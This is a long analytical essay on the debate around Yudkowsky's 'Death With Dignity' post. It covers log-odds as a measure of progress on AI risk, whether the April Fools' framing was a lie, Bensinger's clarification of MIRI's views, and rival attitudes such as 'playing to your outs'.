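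But people don't know how many opportunities they will get, and this helps his case. Suppose there will be either three or ten. Then doubling every time beats tossing every time as long as the chance of getting ten is more than about 1.2 per cent. Even if ten opportunities are very unlikely, the possibility matters a lot because careful people would probably survive if they got that many. These figures are invented, and a real gamble would rarely be so clear, but someone who expects to run out of opportunities may still be right to act as though more are coming.

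Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, took up the same difficulty in December 2022, in the last essay of his series. He thought people around him had learned to distrust their natural caution about gambles, partly because they believed the world was ending. Long-term caution is hard to justify when little time is left, and someone who expects to lose has a reason to take risks. He replied that if the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so its best hope is that they are wrong. In that case, nobody should want mistaken people to take big risks on everyone's behalf. He cited Yudkowsky's post here and called it fitting that dignity points are linear in log odds.

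That is a good reason for caution about gambles that could ruin a world in better shape than you think. It also relies on the hopeful case, where counting average bits went most wrong in the earlier example. Garrabrant was less worried than the commenter about incoherence because he did not accept that a rational person must have the kind of preferences von Neumann and Morgenstern described. But he admitted that he had no complete theory to replace theirs, writing that he didn't "have the math".

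### Why not raise the forecast straight away?

The commenter who had raised the lottery objection was not fully satisfied. Anyone who expects a series of projects to improve the odds should raise their estimate now, before any of them happens. Someone who would otherwise say 0.1 per cent, but knows that ten more doublings of the odds are coming, should say 50.6 per cent today.

The principle behind this is conservation of expected evidence. Your present estimate must equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by their probability. If you now say 0.1 per cent, and there is a one-in-ten chance that next year's news will raise this to 0.5 per cent, then it must fall to about 0.056 per cent in the other nine cases, or today's estimate is too low.

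In that example, the log odds fall by about half a bit on average, although the average chance of survival does not change. When the chance is well below even, an honest forecaster should expect to lose bits on average as news comes in, because small chances usually shrink and occasionally grow a lot. This gives a mathematical reading of an odd remark in the post, where Yudkowsky predicts more bad news that nobody specifically expected, then adds that good forecasters already knew, in general, that it would go that way.

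To measure dignity, people need to compare humanity's current odds of survival with what the odds would have been if nobody had done the work, rather than with last year's odds. A project can earn one bit of dignity even in a year when the forecast falls by two bits. Nobody can observe the world without the project, so in practice every figure for dignity is a fairly rough estimate.

The commenter allowed that a person with a concrete model of the next few projects might not make the abstract adjustment to the forecast. The commenter also came to see improving the log odds as a "nice heuristic" for improving a plan step by step, and compared it to WalkSAT, a computer method for solving puzzles made of many conditions. Only a solution that meets every condition counts, but if the program recorded no progress until it found one, it would have very little information to guide its search. WalkSAT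 instead changes one setting at a time, mostly to reduce the number of unmet conditions. Similarly, programmers training an AI to finish a video game may reward it for clearing levels or collecting keys.

The comparison also shows where the heuristic can fail. Sometimes every small change makes the count worse, even though a better solution exists further away. WalkSAT deals with this by making some changes at random. People who always choose the project that gains the most bits that month could get stuck in the same way, for instance by refusing to spend two years training researchers.

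Yudkowsky thought the main benefit was emotional, because people can't feel much reward for the final result of a long campaign but can feel rewarded for each bit, provided the bits lead towards good long-term play. He recommended chasing bits "at least until you're out of the curve's basement", the nearly flat part where survival is very unlikely. Another reader found this explanation very clarifying and thought it should have been in the post. It does answer much of the incoherence objection. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the forum, accepts maximizing log odds for the sake of argument but calls "dying with dignity" a demotivating way to do it.

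### Dignity and maxipok

Another commenter asked whether aiming for dignity differed in practice from following "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that people should maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. If not, the commenter wanted to know why Yudkowsky had used logarithms.

A reader replied that the post was maxipok with some additions, namely the low default chance of success and the warnings in Q2 about wishful plans. Those are claims about the world, and someone following maxipok could accept them without using log odds.

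Yudkowsky's reply about bankrolls leads to much the same answer. If people should aim to maximize absolute probability in the long term, then dignity is a way of following maxipok, and they should follow maxipok when the two conflict. The logarithm makes small gains look large enough to work for. It also simplifies the arithmetic, since people can add bits instead of multiplying odds.

Bostrom's rule differs from Yudkowsky's definition in what counts as success. Bostrom's existential catastrophes include futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved, such as a world dictatorship that never ends. Yudkowsky's definition mentions only survival, so read literally, it would count a plan that led to such a dictatorship as a full success. At least one defender took him to mean survival followed by a flourishing civilization, which would remove the difference.

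### Measuring progress without agreeing on the odds

Christiano liked the unit for a different reason. He thought people with very different views about alignment could more easily agree that something reduces the danger by one bit than that it cuts the danger by half. Raemon, another commenter, was surprised, because he had not seen anyone estimate the chance of success rigorously enough for the mathematics to be useful. He asked whether log odds had ever helped in a real conversation.

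Christiano answered with a hypothetical example. Suppose he puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Yudkowsky puts it at 99 per cent. Researchers then find a practical way to interpret an AI system's knowledge of the world, and the method suggests that other hard problems are easier than they looked. Christiano might lower his estimate to 10 per cent and Yudkowsky his to 98. Christiano would then think the breakthrough had halved the risk, while Yudkowsky would think it had removed about a hundredth of it.

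Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agree on how much the work helps when the gain is measured in bits. Christiano's odds of survival rise from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a gain of 1.17 bits. Yudkowsky's rise from 1 to 99 to 2 to 98, a gain of 1.01 bits. Christiano thought that measuring in bits separated how much the work helps from how likely humanity is to fail anyway, and that they disagreed mostly about the likelihood of failure.

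Another commenter gave the example of a combination lock in the dark. You can't see how many dials it has, but you learn that the first digit is 3. With ten possible digits, this is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If you think the lock has three dials, you have 6.64 bits to go, while a friend who thinks it has ten has 29.88 to go, but you can still agree about the first digit. The commenter suggested that optimists and pessimists might likewise agree that training AI systems with human feedback is a useful part of the solution, because nobody has to specify by hand exactly what the system should aim for.

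The lock analogy is slightly misleading because its bits measure the chance of guessing the combination rather than the odds. The two are almost the same when the chance is small, but they diverge as it approaches certainty. On a three-dial lock, learning the last digit raises the chance from one in ten to certainty, which is still 3.32 bits of information but an infinite gain in log odds. More importantly, everyone knows that a lock has dials and that each correct digit helps, whereas researchers often disagree about whether a piece of alignment work contributes to a solution at all.

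Thomas Kwa, another commenter, gave conditions under which the agreement would be exact. Suppose alignment succeeds if research quality passes some threshold, and that quality is uncertain in advance. If it follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, the log odds of success are proportional to the distance between the average quality and the threshold. Work that raises the average by one unit then adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold is, so an optimist who thinks the threshold is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high will give that work the same score.

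With a normal distribution, an optimist and a pessimist can score the same work differently. Suppose the work raises the average by half a standard deviation. For an optimist who thinks the threshold is exactly at the average, the chance of success rises from 50 to 69 per cent, a gain of 1.2 bits. For a pessimist who thinks the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, it rises from 0.13 to 0.62 per cent, a gain of 2.2 bits, so the pessimist should give the work almost twice as much dignity. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth, so measuring in bits will reduce some disagreements but will not always remove them.

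Even people who agreed exactly about bits would need to know more to decide how to spend their time. In Christiano's example, the breakthrough adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival on his estimate and 1 point on Yudkowsky's. That difference may not matter if they are choosing between two alignment projects, because each can rank the projects by bits. But someone choosing between alignment and preventing pandemics needs to know how many lives the work is likely to save, and that number is ten times as high on Christiano's estimate as on Yudkowsky's.

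## Was it a joke? What the authors said

The last question in Yudkowsky's imaginary interview, Q6, is whether the post is an April Fools' joke, and his answer begins "Why, of course!" But Bensinger explained in the comments that only the title and the answer to Q6 were jokes, and Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed his explanation. Without the comments, this was harder to work out at the time than it may seem now.

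Readers had decent reasons to expect a joke. LessWrong's *April Fool's* page describes 1 April as a day for practical jokes and humorous posts, and one of its examples is an announcement that the forum had launched a Substack newsletter. "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" sounds like a similar joke, in which a respectable organization solemnly announces something absurd. Readers couldn't rely on a label to identify jokes, because the forum asks people not to file posts under the April Fool's heading on the day itself, in case it spoils the surprise.

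The date was weaker evidence of a joke for readers in Europe, because it was already 1:43 a.m. on 2 April in London when the post appeared. The post mentions 1 April in Q6, but only after more than 4,000 words.

Those 4,000 words are good evidence that Yudkowsky was serious, since a parody would hardly need a long argument about expected utility or an account of how its author had burned himself out. He had also used the same phrase the previous November. Jeffrey Ladish, who disliked the slogan, wrote in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he had heard Yudkowsky say "basically all those things" on other days of the year. Ladish thought "MIRI announces" might have been a joke but was pretty sure that most of the rest was serious, which is close to what Bensinger said. Yudkowsky also kept defending his forecast in the comments, with no sign of joking.

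Some readers thought the post might be neither entirely a joke nor entirely serious. One wondered whether Yudkowsky thought things were bad but was exaggerating for the occasion. Another thought he was saying true and important things behind "the fool's licence of April 1", presumably a court jester's freedom to tell the king the truth. A reader who found the advice sane and healthy still hedged, attributing the forecast to Yudkowsky "or his April first identity, I guess".

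### The "easy line of retreat"

Just before Q6, the questioner worries that plain talk might drive foolish people to desperation. Yudkowsky answers that people should talk plainly anyway, but that those who might panic should have "an easy line of retreat", like the way out a general may leave the enemy so that they run away instead of fighting. Q6 is meant as a way out for readers who would rather not believe the post.

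After answering "Why, of course!", Yudkowsky corrects himself slightly. He calls the post "a preview of what might be needful to say later", if matters ever get that desperate, because nobody should hear such a thing without warning. The questioner is very relieved. Yudkowsky replies that only the questioner can decide which of the two mental worlds to live in and, when asked how, says to work out what is true and consider nothing else.

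The questioner still wants someone else to supply the answer, and Yudkowsky gives a sarcastic one. He says many effective altruists think it wrong to believe one person without also considering other people's opinions. Lots of very serious people, he says, will tell them that AGI is thirty years away, that this is plenty of time, and that nobody has solidly refuted the various plans for alignment. He expects people who are very moved by this to be happier, more productive and less disruptive if they keep believing it.

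The questioner then asks about giving the gloomy view a small probability. Yudkowsky would prefer that they didn't, or that they used it only as a reason to stay out of the pessimists' way. He ends by telling them to have fun.

Readers who want comfort can stop at "of course" in Q6, but those who remember Q2 will notice that Yudkowsky called moving to a more comfortable mental world undignified, and will realise that he doesn't think much of people who do it. Q6 works badly for readers who sincerely want to know what he believes and can't tell. One took the "yes" for sarcasm but still had to ask whether MIRI stood by the post. Another spent so long deciding whether these were Yudkowsky's real opinions, or only ones he might hold in future, that they hesitated to call the post candid.

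### Was the answer a lie?

In Q4 Yudkowsky had told people not to lie to the public to keep it calm. One commenter thought he had done just that in Q6. If Yudkowsky really believed things were this desperate, the commenter would consider his answer a lie unless he made clear that he hadn't meant to suggest otherwise. Yudkowsky had already given some evidence of what he believed when someone hoping to enter the field at the "eleventh hour" asked him for advice. He replied that he had none, because it wasn't clear to him what made a difference any more.

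Yudkowsky answered, "Lies are intended to deceive." He thinks that if he says he is a teapot, and everyone knows he isn't, people shouldn't use the same word for this as for misleading someone about a sexually transmitted disease. He added that 1 April is an unusually good day for saying things that can be said only with literally false statements.

The teapot example works only if everyone really does know. The commenter asked what everyone was supposed to know in this case, since it had been unclear whether Yudkowsky believed his own forecast. The commenter also argued that the date was not a sufficient excuse. If someone makes a claim on 1 April, then says "April Fools!" and offers a different claim as the truth, they are professing to have stopped joking. If they don't believe the new claim, and some listeners could plausibly think they do, then it is a lie even on 1 April. In Q6 the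 new claim is that the post is only a preview for worse times.

This is a strong argument, and the teapot example doesn't refute it. Somebody asked whether more than 90 per cent of readers would have known that the "April Fools" part was untrue. Nobody measured this, but certainly not every reader knew, because several people asked in the comments whether the post was a joke or MIRI's policy.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a lie must be intended to deceive. Krstic (2021) discusses bald-faced lies, in which the speaker thinks the listener already knows the truth. In one example, a woman catches her husband with betting tickets from that afternoon's races, and he tells her he wasn't gambling. He can hardly expect her to believe him, but it seems natural to say he lied. Those who think lying requires an intention to deceive reply that some of these speakers do mean to deceive in some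 sense. The dispute matters less for Q6 than for the teapot, because some of Yudkowsky's readers did not already know the truth.

In his essay *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky had discussed a stricter standard than the one he used here, a "wizard's oath" never to say anything literally false. He thought one advantage of the oath was that checking every sentence for literal truth teaches people to notice their own half-truths. "Why, of course!" would break the oath. A reply, *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful …*, objects that words mean different things in different contexts, so it is often unclear what counts as literally false. This helps Yudkowsky a little, because "of course" may not mean yes when said in a teasing enough tone.

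*Meta-Honesty* also describes how to avoid a question honestly by having a consistent policy of refusing to answer it. If you never say which submarines are carrying nuclear weapons, your silence about a particular submarine reveals nothing and you don't have to lie. Yudkowsky could have done something similar in Q6 by only telling the questioner to find out what was true, but he said yes first.

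Vaniver, the commenter who had defended bits as a unit, agreed that it was bad form to say something true, announce an April Fools' joke and then say something false, but called this "collusion" rather than lying. Vaniver compared it to letting a cook believe you enjoyed the meal because the cook would rather believe that than know the truth. On this view, a lie usually serves the liar at the other person's expense, whereas collusion gives both people what they want. Vaniver thought Yudkowsky was offering an excuse to anyone who needed to dismiss him for the sake of their mental health.

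That is probably a fair description of what he intended, but it works better at a dinner table than on a public forum, because the cook is one person who wants the compliment. Yudkowsky was writing both for people who wanted comfort and for people who wanted the truth, and he could not offer the falsehood only to those who would welcome it. He had also objected in Q4 to deceiving people paternalistically.

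One reader saw nothing dishonest in this and did not feel deceived. The reader thought Yudkowsky had openly made it impossible to tell whether he believed what he was saying, but had no idea why he would want to. Still, Yudkowsky had given a false answer that he expected some people to believe, even if he disguised it thinly. His accuser had left room for a clarification, and Yudkowsky soon endorsed one.

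### Bensinger's clarification

Bensinger was addressing a reader who wanted a clear answer on whether "Death With Dignity" was MIRI's policy. He said the post honestly represented Yudkowsky's "super doomy" feelings about the risk from AI. He said it also described an attitude that Yudkowsky found relatively motivating, and sincerely recommended that attitude to others who shared his pessimism, as a way to avoid fooling themselves.

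Bensinger thought the title was a joke because death with dignity can't be an organization's strategy. Neither a belief that catastrophe is likely nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy. The answer to Q6 was a joke because Yudkowsky was half-pretending that everything before it had been one. Bensinger denied that the post was a preview of what might need saying later, so the commenter was right to call that claim untrue.

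He then listed five things the title might mean, and marked each one true or false:

| Possible meaning of the title | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| The largest group in MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thinks humanity's chance of success is very low, and will run MIRI accordingly | True |
| Everyone on MIRI's research team thinks the chance is extremely low, say below 5 per cent | False |
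| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False |
| MIRI has decided to give up on reducing the risk from AI | False, "obviously" |
| MIRI is making pessimism part of its identity and will refuse to become more hopeful if things improve | False, "obviously" |

Bensinger added that pessimism among MIRI's leaders was not very new, and cited the 5 per cent estimate attributed to Soares in 2014. Individual researchers could also choose their own direction without approval from Yudkowsky or Soares. The title therefore wrongly suggested a sudden change of policy, though it accurately conveyed that the people with the most influence expected to fail.

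He didn't know exactly why Yudkowsky had written the post when he did, but guessed at three main reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares had gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier" over the years. They had become less sure which actions would most reduce the danger. As a result, they now put more hope in candid conversation and in producing more people who think exceptionally clearly. Both men endorsed the comment, so his guess carries more weight than an outsider's.

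Bensinger argued that pessimism at MIRI was not unanimous, citing a survey he had run a year earlier. In it, five MIRI researchers had estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Their answers were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. The implied chances of avoiding this outcome range from 2 to 34 per cent, and only two of the five are below 5 per cent.

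The question covers more than extinction, since it includes futures in which people survive but are much worse off than they might have been. It leaves out disasters in which AI does exactly what its owners want. The answers are therefore only a rough guide to what these five people thought about survival.

Five replies are too few to show what most MIRI researchers believed, and Bensinger warned that the whole team might be much more or much less pessimistic, depending on who had chosen to answer. But one exception disproves a claim about everyone, and he had three. All three could have lost hope in the year since the survey, although Bensinger doubted that the range of views had changed a lot. To drop below 5 per cent, each would have needed to lower their odds by at least about three bits, or a factor of eight.

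The replies also show how much people at MIRI disagreed. The most hopeful respondent gave odds of success about 25 times as high as the least hopeful did, a gap of 4.7 bits. Three of the five put the chance of avoiding such a future at 30 per cent or more, so they had little need for the attitude MIRI was supposedly adopting.

### How low is "0 per cent"?

Bensinger did not count the post's "0 per cent" among the jokes. He said it wasn't strictly literal, but only because Yudkowsky usually writes colloquially. Raemon saw no reason to doubt Yudkowsky's word, but had no idea whether he meant something like 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001.

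Bensinger thought the zero was obviously not literal, because the post discusses at length how humanity might survive. He took it to mean a chance too low to estimate easily, and low enough that people could make a lot of progress without reaching 10 per cent. Another reader asked whether it could be one in a billion. Bensinger said he would be "shocked beyond shocked" if Yudkowsky's estimate were that low, and that he probably wouldn't believe him. One in 100,000 was also far below Bensinger's own estimate, but it didn't convince him there had been a misunderstanding.

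This roughly shows how a close colleague understood the forecast, but the range is very wide. Yudkowsky had endorsed the statement that his zero was not literal, but it did not include a replacement figure.

### Complaints about the joke

Some readers were not satisfied, including one who had strongly downvoted the post and suspected that Yudkowsky had used April Fools' Day to give himself plausible deniability for extreme claims with little support. After he endorsed Bensinger's comment, he could no longer disown the forecast as a joke. The complaint that the claims had little support was fairer, since he had not yet published most of his reasons.

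The same reader pointed out that the title promised a new strategy but the post said little about what MIRI would do differently. Four people with professional ties to MIRI, including Bensinger, had already commented without settling this. The reader wanted Soares and Malo Bourgon, as MIRI's leaders, to explain the organization's position separately from Yudkowsky's writing. Bensinger's clarification only partly met this request. Soares endorsed it, but so did Yudkowsky, and it still explained Yudkowsky's post. Another reader suggested a more accurate headline, in the style of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, in which Yudkowsky announced the strategy on MIRI's behalf.

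One reader found the clarification helpful but thought the confusion was unsurprising, because the post contained jokes about which parts were jokes. The reader also wanted to know what other researchers should do, since Yudkowsky seemed to think nearly every approach would fail but presumably didn't want everyone to give up or work for MIRI. Some people felt "hung out to dry".

Bensinger replied that people should keep trying to solve alignment, especially in new ways. He thought the biggest obstacle was that nobody understands the systems that current methods produce, so researchers could look for ways to understand them or for other methods that would produce more understandable systems. They could also work out in advance what evidence would suggest that a miracle, in Yudkowsky's sense, was happening, and build teams able to take advantage of it. For example, he proposed developing a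 group like Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, until it was among the best in the world at running machine-learning experiments. He admitted that MIRI was overdue to publish a proper account of its strategy. His list, which appeared well down in the comments, was much closer to a strategy than anything in the post.

The harshest complaint came from a commenter who called it unhelpful, and even mean-spirited, to blur sarcasm and sincerity in such a bleak and confident piece when many readers treated Yudkowsky as an authority. Bensinger's explanation doesn't remove this objection, and some people found the uncertainty itself distressing. A less influential writer could have made the same joke more safely, because fewer people would have changed their plans after reading it.

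On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader later said that the word "dignity", which Soares had used in a subsequent article, was upsetting. A defender of the April post apologised for the distress and agreed that the post "shouldn't have been framed as an April Fool's thing", but didn't know whether such complaints would persuade Yudkowsky or Soares to drop the word. In the argument about lying, Yudkowsky himself had defended his use of the date.

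The defender assumed that Yudkowsky hadn't expected the post to have such a large impact, because he had said much the same thing in November. That would explain why the joke went wrong. People who had followed the earlier discussions knew what he believed, so to them "of course" was obviously untrue, much like a man saying he was a teapot. But the post also reached people who didn't know his views, including a newcomer to LessWrong who had clicked on it after recognising Yudkowsky's name and wanted to know why everyone there agreed that AI would destroy the planet.

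## Rival ways to face long odds

One commenter, AI_WAIFU, objected to Yudkowsky's advice without debating his forecast, replying, "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU thought that, whatever the best course of action might be, aiming to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally much the same as giving up.

AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth having, described in the comment as "a catgirl volcano lair". If humanity did survive, AI_WAIFU also didn't want to remember having aimed for anything less. AI_WAIFU predicted that the post would push people towards "ineffective doomerism" rather than the careful work Yudkowsky wanted.

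It also criticizes the post for contradicting Yudkowsky's long novel about a rational Harry Potter, who does not take this attitude to death. One reader answered that Harry doesn't exist, so his attitude is irrelevant. Another replied that Yudkowsky had created Harry to show how a rational hero ought to behave, so readers could fairly prefer the novel's advice to the post's. Someone else suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, to keep the grim odds while motivating people better.

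Bensinger said he loved both the post and the reply. He took AI_WAIFU to be disputing a claim about psychology, not the forecast. He thought pursuing dignity helps people who might otherwise lose sight of reality, while AI_WAIFU's defiance helps people who might lose motivation. He advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. He would not have recommended "death with dignity" to everyone doing good work on humanity's long-term future.

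This is sensible, but it may favour defiance. People usually notice when they have lost the will to work but are much less likely to notice when they have lost touch with reality, so an attitude can seem to be working when it isn't.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted more of the post than AI_WAIFU did. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival. He thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and objected only to the name. When he searched online for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. The phrase made him imagine somebody peaceful who had stopped fighting to survive.

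His alternative came from a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix about the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far enough behind will lose even if they limit the damage, as losing players are tempted to do. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, known as outs, and plan for drawing one. If the opponent is about to win and only two of the 40 cards left in the player's deck could prevent it, the player has a 5 per cent chance of drawing one next. They should play this turn as if they will, because otherwise they lose whatever they do.

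Good players don't deceive themselves about their chances, but they keep trying to win until the game is over. Ladish therefore thought people could be as honest about the odds as Yudkowsky wanted and still keep hope, which he found useful for getting up in the morning.

The card player reasons much like the questioner in Q2, whom Yudkowsky had criticised for betting on a favourite scheme. Ladish saw the danger and told readers not to assume that any particular unlikely scheme would work. They might have to spend most of their time looking for outs, for instance by searching for very talented researchers or for policies that would slow the race to build AGI. He also distinguished comfortable assumptions from things that must go right for humanity to survive. A successful plan will probably need several such things, and he thought it reasonable to start on one even if the others seemed unlikely.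 That is fair if the thing is necessary, but people can easily convince themselves that a scheme they like is necessary.

### Problems with the card game

Magic players know what is in their decks, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Joe Collman, a commenter, thought Ladish had understated this difference. He argued that people who play to the outs they can think of will feel they are playing to all of them, even while they ruin others they haven't noticed. He recommended imagining someone screaming "YOU WILL NEVER KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" until the idea becomes instinctive. He guessed that Yudkowsky had chosen "dignity" because it suggests caution.

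Another reader pointed out that one of your outs may be that the next few turns go better than you expect. If there is a one-in-five chance that your opponent can't win next turn, and careful play would then give you an even chance of winning, careful play wins 10 per cent of the time, twice as often as staking everything on the two cards. The reader concluded that if the real advice was to learn more about the game first, Ladish should drop the phrase.

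Ladish replied that he didn't currently know of any outs. He was working on things an out might require and hoping somebody would find one. He thought increasing dignity was just as hard, because he expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people had found outs and played to them.

Several readers worried that the phrase would encourage reckless plans. Ladish had written that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. One reader objected that if every plan has poor odds, the question is whether the plans with the best odds are crazy or violent. In many games the worst win is better than the best loss, so a player should sacrifice anything for an out, but in life the size of the sacrifice matters. A very large sacrifice might be worth making if it improved the chance of survival by 2 per cent, but not if it improved it by 0.02 per cent.

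Another reader argued that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so even a few people with dangerous plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, isn't very reassuring, since the cult killed more than a dozen people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

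Ladish was also frustrated at having to include such warnings, which he compared to telling people to stand up to bullies and then reminding them not to murder anyone. He thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He also thought Yudkowsky was very good at finding flaws in plans, but that this did not encourage anyone to produce better ones.

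Magic also has only one player on each side. One reader imagined a hundred people without shared leadership, all playing to their outs, and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff" at cross-purposes. This reader also disliked Yudkowsky's slogan and suggested "die fighting with dignity" as a slight improvement. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, but not that his own phrase should replace it in general.

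### Advice for people who had just read the post

*A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2022), published on 13 April, gave a more detailed warning about people acting alone. Ruby had seen many proposals on the forum for political action, which is often irreversible and affects everyone working on the problem. The guide mentions the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful plan is more likely to go ahead when any member of a group can act without the others' agreement. If a hundred people independently consider the same harmful plan, and each has a 2 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking it good, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them will go ahead. Ruby suggested that if nobody had tried an obvious plan, it was probably because others had seen the risks.

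The guide also tells readers to be gentle with themselves, take their time and avoid rash action. Even the people who expected AGI soonest were thinking in years rather than weeks. Ruby argued that if the situation called for bold new plans, it had already called for them before the post appeared. The guide refers readers to Yudkowsky, Ladish and Alex Turner on attitudes, without choosing between them. It adds only that any attitude should keep people in touch with reality, even when that is uncomfortable.

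Ruby's first piece of advice was to form your own view of the danger. One lay reader had followed the forum for a long time and could explain some of the technical problems, but found this hard because they could not tell which experts were right. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky was an outlier even among people who worked on AI safety and shared much of his outlook, so learning of his extreme pessimism should not much change a sensible average of expert opinion. The commenter thought a 10 per cent risk would be ample cause for concern, so a reader could work on the problem without adopting an attitude meant for near-certain defeat.

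### Turner and the locked vault

Turner, an alignment researcher, also assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) lists his essay, *Emotionally Confronting a Probably Doomed World*, with Ladish's under determination, and Yudkowsky's post under wellbeing. Turner thought people were acting like characters in a tragedy, who have to become miserable once they know how it ends. He wrote that no theorem about rational agents requires this, and that people can believe the future is bleak and still feel strong and healthy.

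Turner compared Yudkowsky's advice to telling a man that his mother is starving in a locked vault and that he is no burglar. The man is then told to look for dignified plans, which would help if somebody had installed the door badly, without expecting to open it. Turner would rather look for plans that get her out, while remembering how unlikely they are to work. He thought this search was also more likely to turn up dignified plans.

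Turner supported this with Yudkowsky's older essay *Trying to Try*. Suppose a woman wants to try to make a million dollars and has one dollar left after lunch. If she buys a lottery ticket, she can say she tried her best with the money she had. People who aim only to do their best can settle for the first plan they think of, while people who want the result will keep looking for a better one. Turner thought the attitude in the older essay was healthier, but he wasn't trying to catch Yudkowsky in a contradiction.

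Yudkowsky's definition of dignity gives a partial answer, since work earns dignity only if it improves the odds. Another reader later objected to people treating dignity as a reward for trying, saying that work with no chance of helping earns none. But people have to estimate how much dignity they have earned, and they can easily overestimate it. The vault example also has a weakness, because the son can see whether the door has opened, while on Yudkowsky's view an alignment researcher may discover that a plan has failed only when it kills everyone.

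Turner also considered what people should do if they had ten years left. They might go home to their families, but he said he would feel like "a cornered animal", and nobody would be ready to use a miracle if one came. Many goals call for the same first steps, such as gathering resources and learning skills. He therefore expected good plans in a doomed world to look a lot like good plans in a hopeful one.

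He wanted people to list the possible miracles by probability, work out what each would require, and train researchers accordingly. He also proposed cash prizes for good ideas, better-run organizations, and shared childcare and healthcare. Yudkowsky had told one would-be newcomer that he had no advice. Turner said he would warn newcomers that the situation was bleak and that each of them had little chance of saving the world. If they still wanted to help, he would tell them to master machine learning and perhaps see whether Olah could use their help.

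These preparations resemble those Yudkowsky had recommended in November 2021, so the two men disagreed less about what to do than about how to stay motivated. One commenter, who had made a similar complaint about playing to your outs, warned that someone determined to win can forget that they see only a small part of the situation.

### In defence of dignity

Cleo Nardo, who wrote *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, thought changing people's goals was easier than changing their psychology and less distorting than changing their beliefs. Another advantage of using log odds of survival as the goal is that they can improve by degrees, whereas survival itself is all or nothing.

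Nardo compared people who change their goal to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight until their last breath, rather than persuade themselves that a miracle will save them. Nardo recommended trying the attitude for an hour or two, and expected people who found it harmful to stop. That expectation is probably too hopeful, because people can't always stop thinking about a frightening idea when they want to.

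Nardo mostly agreed with Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy took the post to mean that people should improve the odds without doing anything rash or far outside normal behaviour. He argued that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an action, so one that looks bad to a lot of people probably is bad. His rule was to "Default to 3⁄4 utilitarian", meaning that people should judge mostly by consequences but leave some room for ordinary moral caution. On this reading, "dignity" includes a warning against rash action, which Ladish's critics thought his phrase lacked.

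A forum member later quoted someone who defended Yudkowsky's approach and suggested that people like AI_WAIFU see no value in a future where humanity loses, whereas Yudkowsky gives partial credit for coming close. The speaker called this reward shaping, after the practice of rewarding an AI for partial progress towards a goal, and thought it was much healthier. But the partial credit makes sense only as encouragement, because if everyone dies, it makes no difference to them how close they came.

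A commenter on Ladish's post thought the argument for "dignity" depended on how well people can judge small differences. If two plans both seem to give humanity a 0 per cent chance of survival, people can't choose between them by comparing those chances, but they may still be able to see that one is worth three units of dignity and the other four. The commenter compared pursuing dignity to tidying a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are, whereas playing to an out is more like waiting for one particular card.

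The commenter added the condition that people understand dignity as behaving sanely and caring whether humanity survives, not as avoiding a fuss or trying not to look strange. In everyday use the word often means the latter, so people may find dignity easy to judge and still judge it wrongly. Nobody in the discussion had tested whether judging by dignity leads to better choices than roughly estimating probabilities.

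Another reader preferred "dignity" because survival might depend on using a last-minute miracle just before AGI arrives, and it would help if the important people had already come to terms with the danger and weren't panicking for the first time. A different commenter thought the two phrases could work in sequence. Yudkowsky's phrase would first persuade people not to deceive themselves or break moral rules, and many of them would then do better work by thinking about outs from day to day.

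### Whether a tiny chance is enough

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* suggests that people can let themselves feel the bad news and then go on maximizing expected value as usual, without adopting a new goal. On this view, the possible future is so valuable that even a small chance of saving it is worth a great deal. For example, if ten quadrillion people could live in the future, raising the chance of survival by one in a million would save an average of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

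Daniel Speyer distrusted this kind of calculation. He wrote *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* as a speech for Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering with songs, speeches and candles that is popular with LessWrong readers. It begins with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something terrible if you refuse. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the threatened harm is large enough, maximizing expected utility seems to require paying. Speyer argued that a tiny chance of a wonderful future raises the same problem, and that people shouldn't be swayed by how good the future could be if humanity's odds are so low that they need logarithms to track them.

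Speyer also pointed out that a probability can be very low and still be worth acting on. Speyer put the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in 100 million, and it is still worth wearing a seat belt. This weakens the objection to working for survival, because even a one-in-100,000 chance of survival, far below Bensinger's own estimate, is a thousand times the chance of the crash.

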